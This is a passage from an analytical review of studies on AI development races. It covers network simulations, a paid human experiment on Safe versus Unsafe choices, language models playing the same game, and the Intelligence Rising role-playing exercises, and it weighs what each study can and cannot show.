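In these simulations, any player can meet any other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, instead placed players on a network, where they raced against and copied only their neighbours. A grid on which everyone had four neighbours made little difference. But on networks of 1,000 players where most had few links and a few hubs had many, Unsafe play became much rarer in short races.

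An example suggests why. Let s = 1.5, p = 50 per cent and B/W = 100. A hub with 20 Safe neighbours earns 1,000 per round if it plays Safe and 1,500 if it plays Unsafe. But players imitate successful neighbours, and once all the hub's neighbours have copied its Unsafe play, it earns only 750, while a Safe hub with Safe neighbours still earns 1,000. Over time, Safe hubs therefore earn more and attract more imitators.

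Hubs earn more because they compete in more races, and the effect depends on this advantage. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each player's payoff by its number of links, most of the effect disappeared. Networks with hubs also made Unsafe play more common in long races, sometimes when Safe play would have been better for everyone.

The researchers then made some players permanently Safe, starting with the best connected. In short races, a few of these hubs moved much of the population towards Safe play. In a population without a network, converting 10 per cent of the players had very little effect on the rest. These results suggest a regulator could concentrate on a few central developers.

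The result probably does not apply to AGI. Inequality here means taking part in different numbers of contests, as a large technology company that competes in many markets might, rather than having more compute or being ahead. A handful of developers who all compete with each other are closer to the population without a network, which has no hubs.

### People in the same race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which people played a version of this race for money. The researchers recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific, and 340 completed the experiment. Each participant played a company racing against one other participant. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an Unsafe choice moved them one and a half. The table gives a player's earnings per round.

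| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player plays Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, for an expected length of nine. The player who was further ahead won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. The winner, but not the loser, then risked losing everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk p of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

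Two players who always play Safe expect 59 each, and two who always play Unsafe expect 68(1 − p) each. If only one plays Unsafe, that player expects 121.6(1 − p) and the other expects 5.4. Both players do better under mutual Safe play than under mutual Unsafe play if p is above about 13 per cent, but mutual Safe play is an equilibrium only if p is at least about 51 per cent. Mutual Unsafe play is an equilibrium as long as p is no more than about 92 per cent. If players can choose only between these two strategies, the predictions are as follows.

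| Maximum risk | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 0.515 | Both play Unsafe |
| 0.515 to 0.921 | Both play Safe, or both play Unsafe |
| Above 0.921 | Both play Safe |

More flexible strategies change these predictions. A player who plays Unsafe once and Safe from then on beats a rival who always plays Safe by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, this player has a 10 per cent chance of a setback and an expected payoff of about 99, compared with 59 if both players always play Safe. Constant Safe play is therefore never an equilibrium when such strategies are available.

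When Fernández Domingos and Han added two conditional strategies, one starting Safe and one starting Unsafe, the only equilibria at maximum risks of 10 and 60 per cent had both players choosing Unsafe throughout. At 90 per cent, the only equilibrium was the conditional strategy that starts Safe. At that risk, a constantly Unsafe player who beats a conditional one in nine rounds has an expected payoff of about 12, less than the loser's payoff of almost 17. In a simulation with strong imitation, Unsafe play falls from nearly universal to almost nonexistent as the maximum risk rises.

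The participants' behaviour changed much less. After the first round, they chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, and 56 per cent at both 60 and 90. The researchers had preregistered the comparison between 60 and 90 and found no difference. This contradicts the prediction with conditional strategies. It is less surprising if players choose between the two constant strategies, because both risks then fall in the range with two equilibria. The winner's and loser's rates of Unsafe play were correlated within pairs, most strongly at high risk, as one would expect if some pairs settled on Safe play and others on Unsafe.

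The difference between the 10 per cent group and the others is hard to interpret because the researchers added that group later, and 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group. Once they controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the effect of the risk level was no longer statistically clear.

The main findings come from unplanned analyses. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. For players who had just played Safe themselves, the estimated effect was 0.61 in log-odds, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe to 65 per cent. Part of this effect may come from differences between pairs. In the analysis that the researchers had registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being more inclined to Unsafe play, the estimate falls to 0.28 and just misses the usual threshold for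 statistical significance.

Being behind had a smaller effect. If both players had just played Safe, each step of lead lowered the log-odds of choosing Unsafe by 0.30. A player with a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe when level would have a 43 per cent chance when one step ahead and a 57 per cent chance when one step behind. But among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were somewhat more likely to choose it again. A simpler analysis that averages over these situations shows no clear effect of position.

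One reason may be that Unsafe choices put players ahead, so many leaders were inclined to choose Unsafe anyway. The claim in the paper's title therefore holds only in some situations. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict their play.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the two-player game against copies of themselves. For each model, they recorded the sequences of choices made by 60 players and compared them with those of the human participants.

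| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

The models also responded differently to risk. As the maximum risk rose from 10 to 60 and then 90 per cent, Gemini 3 Flash's rate of Unsafe play fell from 100 to 72 and then 54 per cent, while GPT-5-nano's stayed between 12 and 15 per cent.

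Claude Opus 5, playing against a copy of itself, chose Unsafe almost all the time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. It chose Unsafe 33 per cent of the time on average, which implies that it chose Safe at the middle risk. At each level, this gave both copies more than if both had chosen the opposite: 61 instead of 59 at the lowest risk, and 59 instead of 27 at the middle one. But competing developers, unlike a model playing a copy of itself, cannot count on their rivals to reason the same way they do.

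Pham and colleagues also sorted the sequences of play into 11 common patterns. All 11 occurred among people, but 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three of them, and all of Claude Opus 5's into two. Several copies of one model are therefore a poor substitute for a group of people. The rival's last move was the best predictor of the next move for both people and Claude Sonnet 5, but it predicted almost nothing about GPT-5-nano's.

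The instructions given to a model could affect its play more than the game did. When the researchers told models how much risk their company's executive accepted, replacing the most cautious description with the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. These results provide little evidence about how a model would play without such a description.

It is also unclear how well the seven models in the comparison understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension in detail on another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out how a move changed the race only 22 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent of the time. The seven models may have understood the game better than Qwen did, but we can't tell from their choices alone.

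Two of the models also played in groups of three, four and five. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent, so neither showed a steady trend. The payoffs also changed with group size, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of having more rivals. When everyone plays Safe, each player gains 1 per round in a group of two but loses 0.2 in a group of five, because more players share the same market while each still pays the full cost of safety.

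In these groups, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 per cent of the time when it was last and 20 per cent when it led, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. When the executive was described as bold, the model chose Unsafe more often when it led (63 per cent) than when it was last (50 per cent). Pham and colleagues suspect this is because choosing Unsafe had put it in the lead. GPT-5.4-nano's choices hardly depended on its position.

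### Role-playing exercises

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which players can negotiate, spy and make promises, unlike players in the experiments above. Two teams play governments, usually those of the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn, the teams choose policies and divide their research effort, and they can keep some actions secret. If a team builds AI powerful enough to transform society, a dice roll usually helps decide whether it is safe.

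The paper covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, most with 8 to 12 players. Companies usually ended up racing each other, and they often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it internally. Teams stole each other's research and secretly violated agreements to slow down. Countries that were losing sometimes used force to stop the leader from deploying its system.

Teams that left negotiations until the end often made hurried deals that somebody broke in the closing minutes. Game theory predicts such betrayals when players know which period is the last. The best results came when teams recognised the danger early, built trust over several years of game time and agreed on strict verification.

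These patterns resemble many of the models' predictions, but the game's rules help produce them, because its designers deliberately made companies race ahead unless governments acted early. The evidence consists of the recollections of three facilitators, who helped design the game and wrote the paper with one colleague. They had written reports on only 17 of the 43 games. Many players came from groups already interested in the risks of AI and may have expected a race. Nobody varied the monitoring or the payoffs systematically, so the games can't show what caused the defections.

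### Predictions about defection

Trigger strategies work only if developers respond to a rival's racing by racing themselves. People in the experiment did this to some extent, which gives some support to the argument that a country that races encourages its rivals to race. But the response was too weak to deter anyone. Playing Unsafe immediately earned a player 1.4 more. If it also raised the rival's chance of playing Unsafe in the next round by 15 percentage points, as estimated above, the player's expected loss in that round was only 0.06, apart from any effect on the prize.

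Players who fell behind after mutual Safe play behaved consistently with the prediction in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a laggard may gamble. The experiment could not test whether laggards give up, as they do in patent-race models, because continuing cost nothing and Unsafe play always paid more in the current round.

It also could not test how people respond to a catastrophe that everyone shares. Players could avoid the setback by losing the race, but a developer that lost the race to AGI would still suffer a shared catastrophe. If a single random draw decided, with probability p, whether both players lost everything, a player who chose Safe against an Unsafe opponent would expect 5.4(1 − p), compared with 68(1 − p) for also choosing Unsafe. Mutual Unsafe play would then be an equilibrium at any risk below 100 per cent, and the cutoff of 0.921 would disappear.

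The stakes were also small. Someone playing online for a £2 prize may think less carefully than a company or government would, but a company has far more to gain by racing, so it is unclear whether real developers would race more or less than the participants did.

Participants saw their rival's choice after every round, so their behaviour provides no evidence about secret defection. A similar experiment could test secret defection by delaying this information. In the first prisoner's dilemma, for example, an agreement needs a discount factor of at least 0.5 over the time players take to respond to a defection. With a 20 per cent chance of the game ending after each round, the agreement can survive if players respond within three rounds (0.8³ = 0.51), but not if they need four (0.8⁴ = 0.41).
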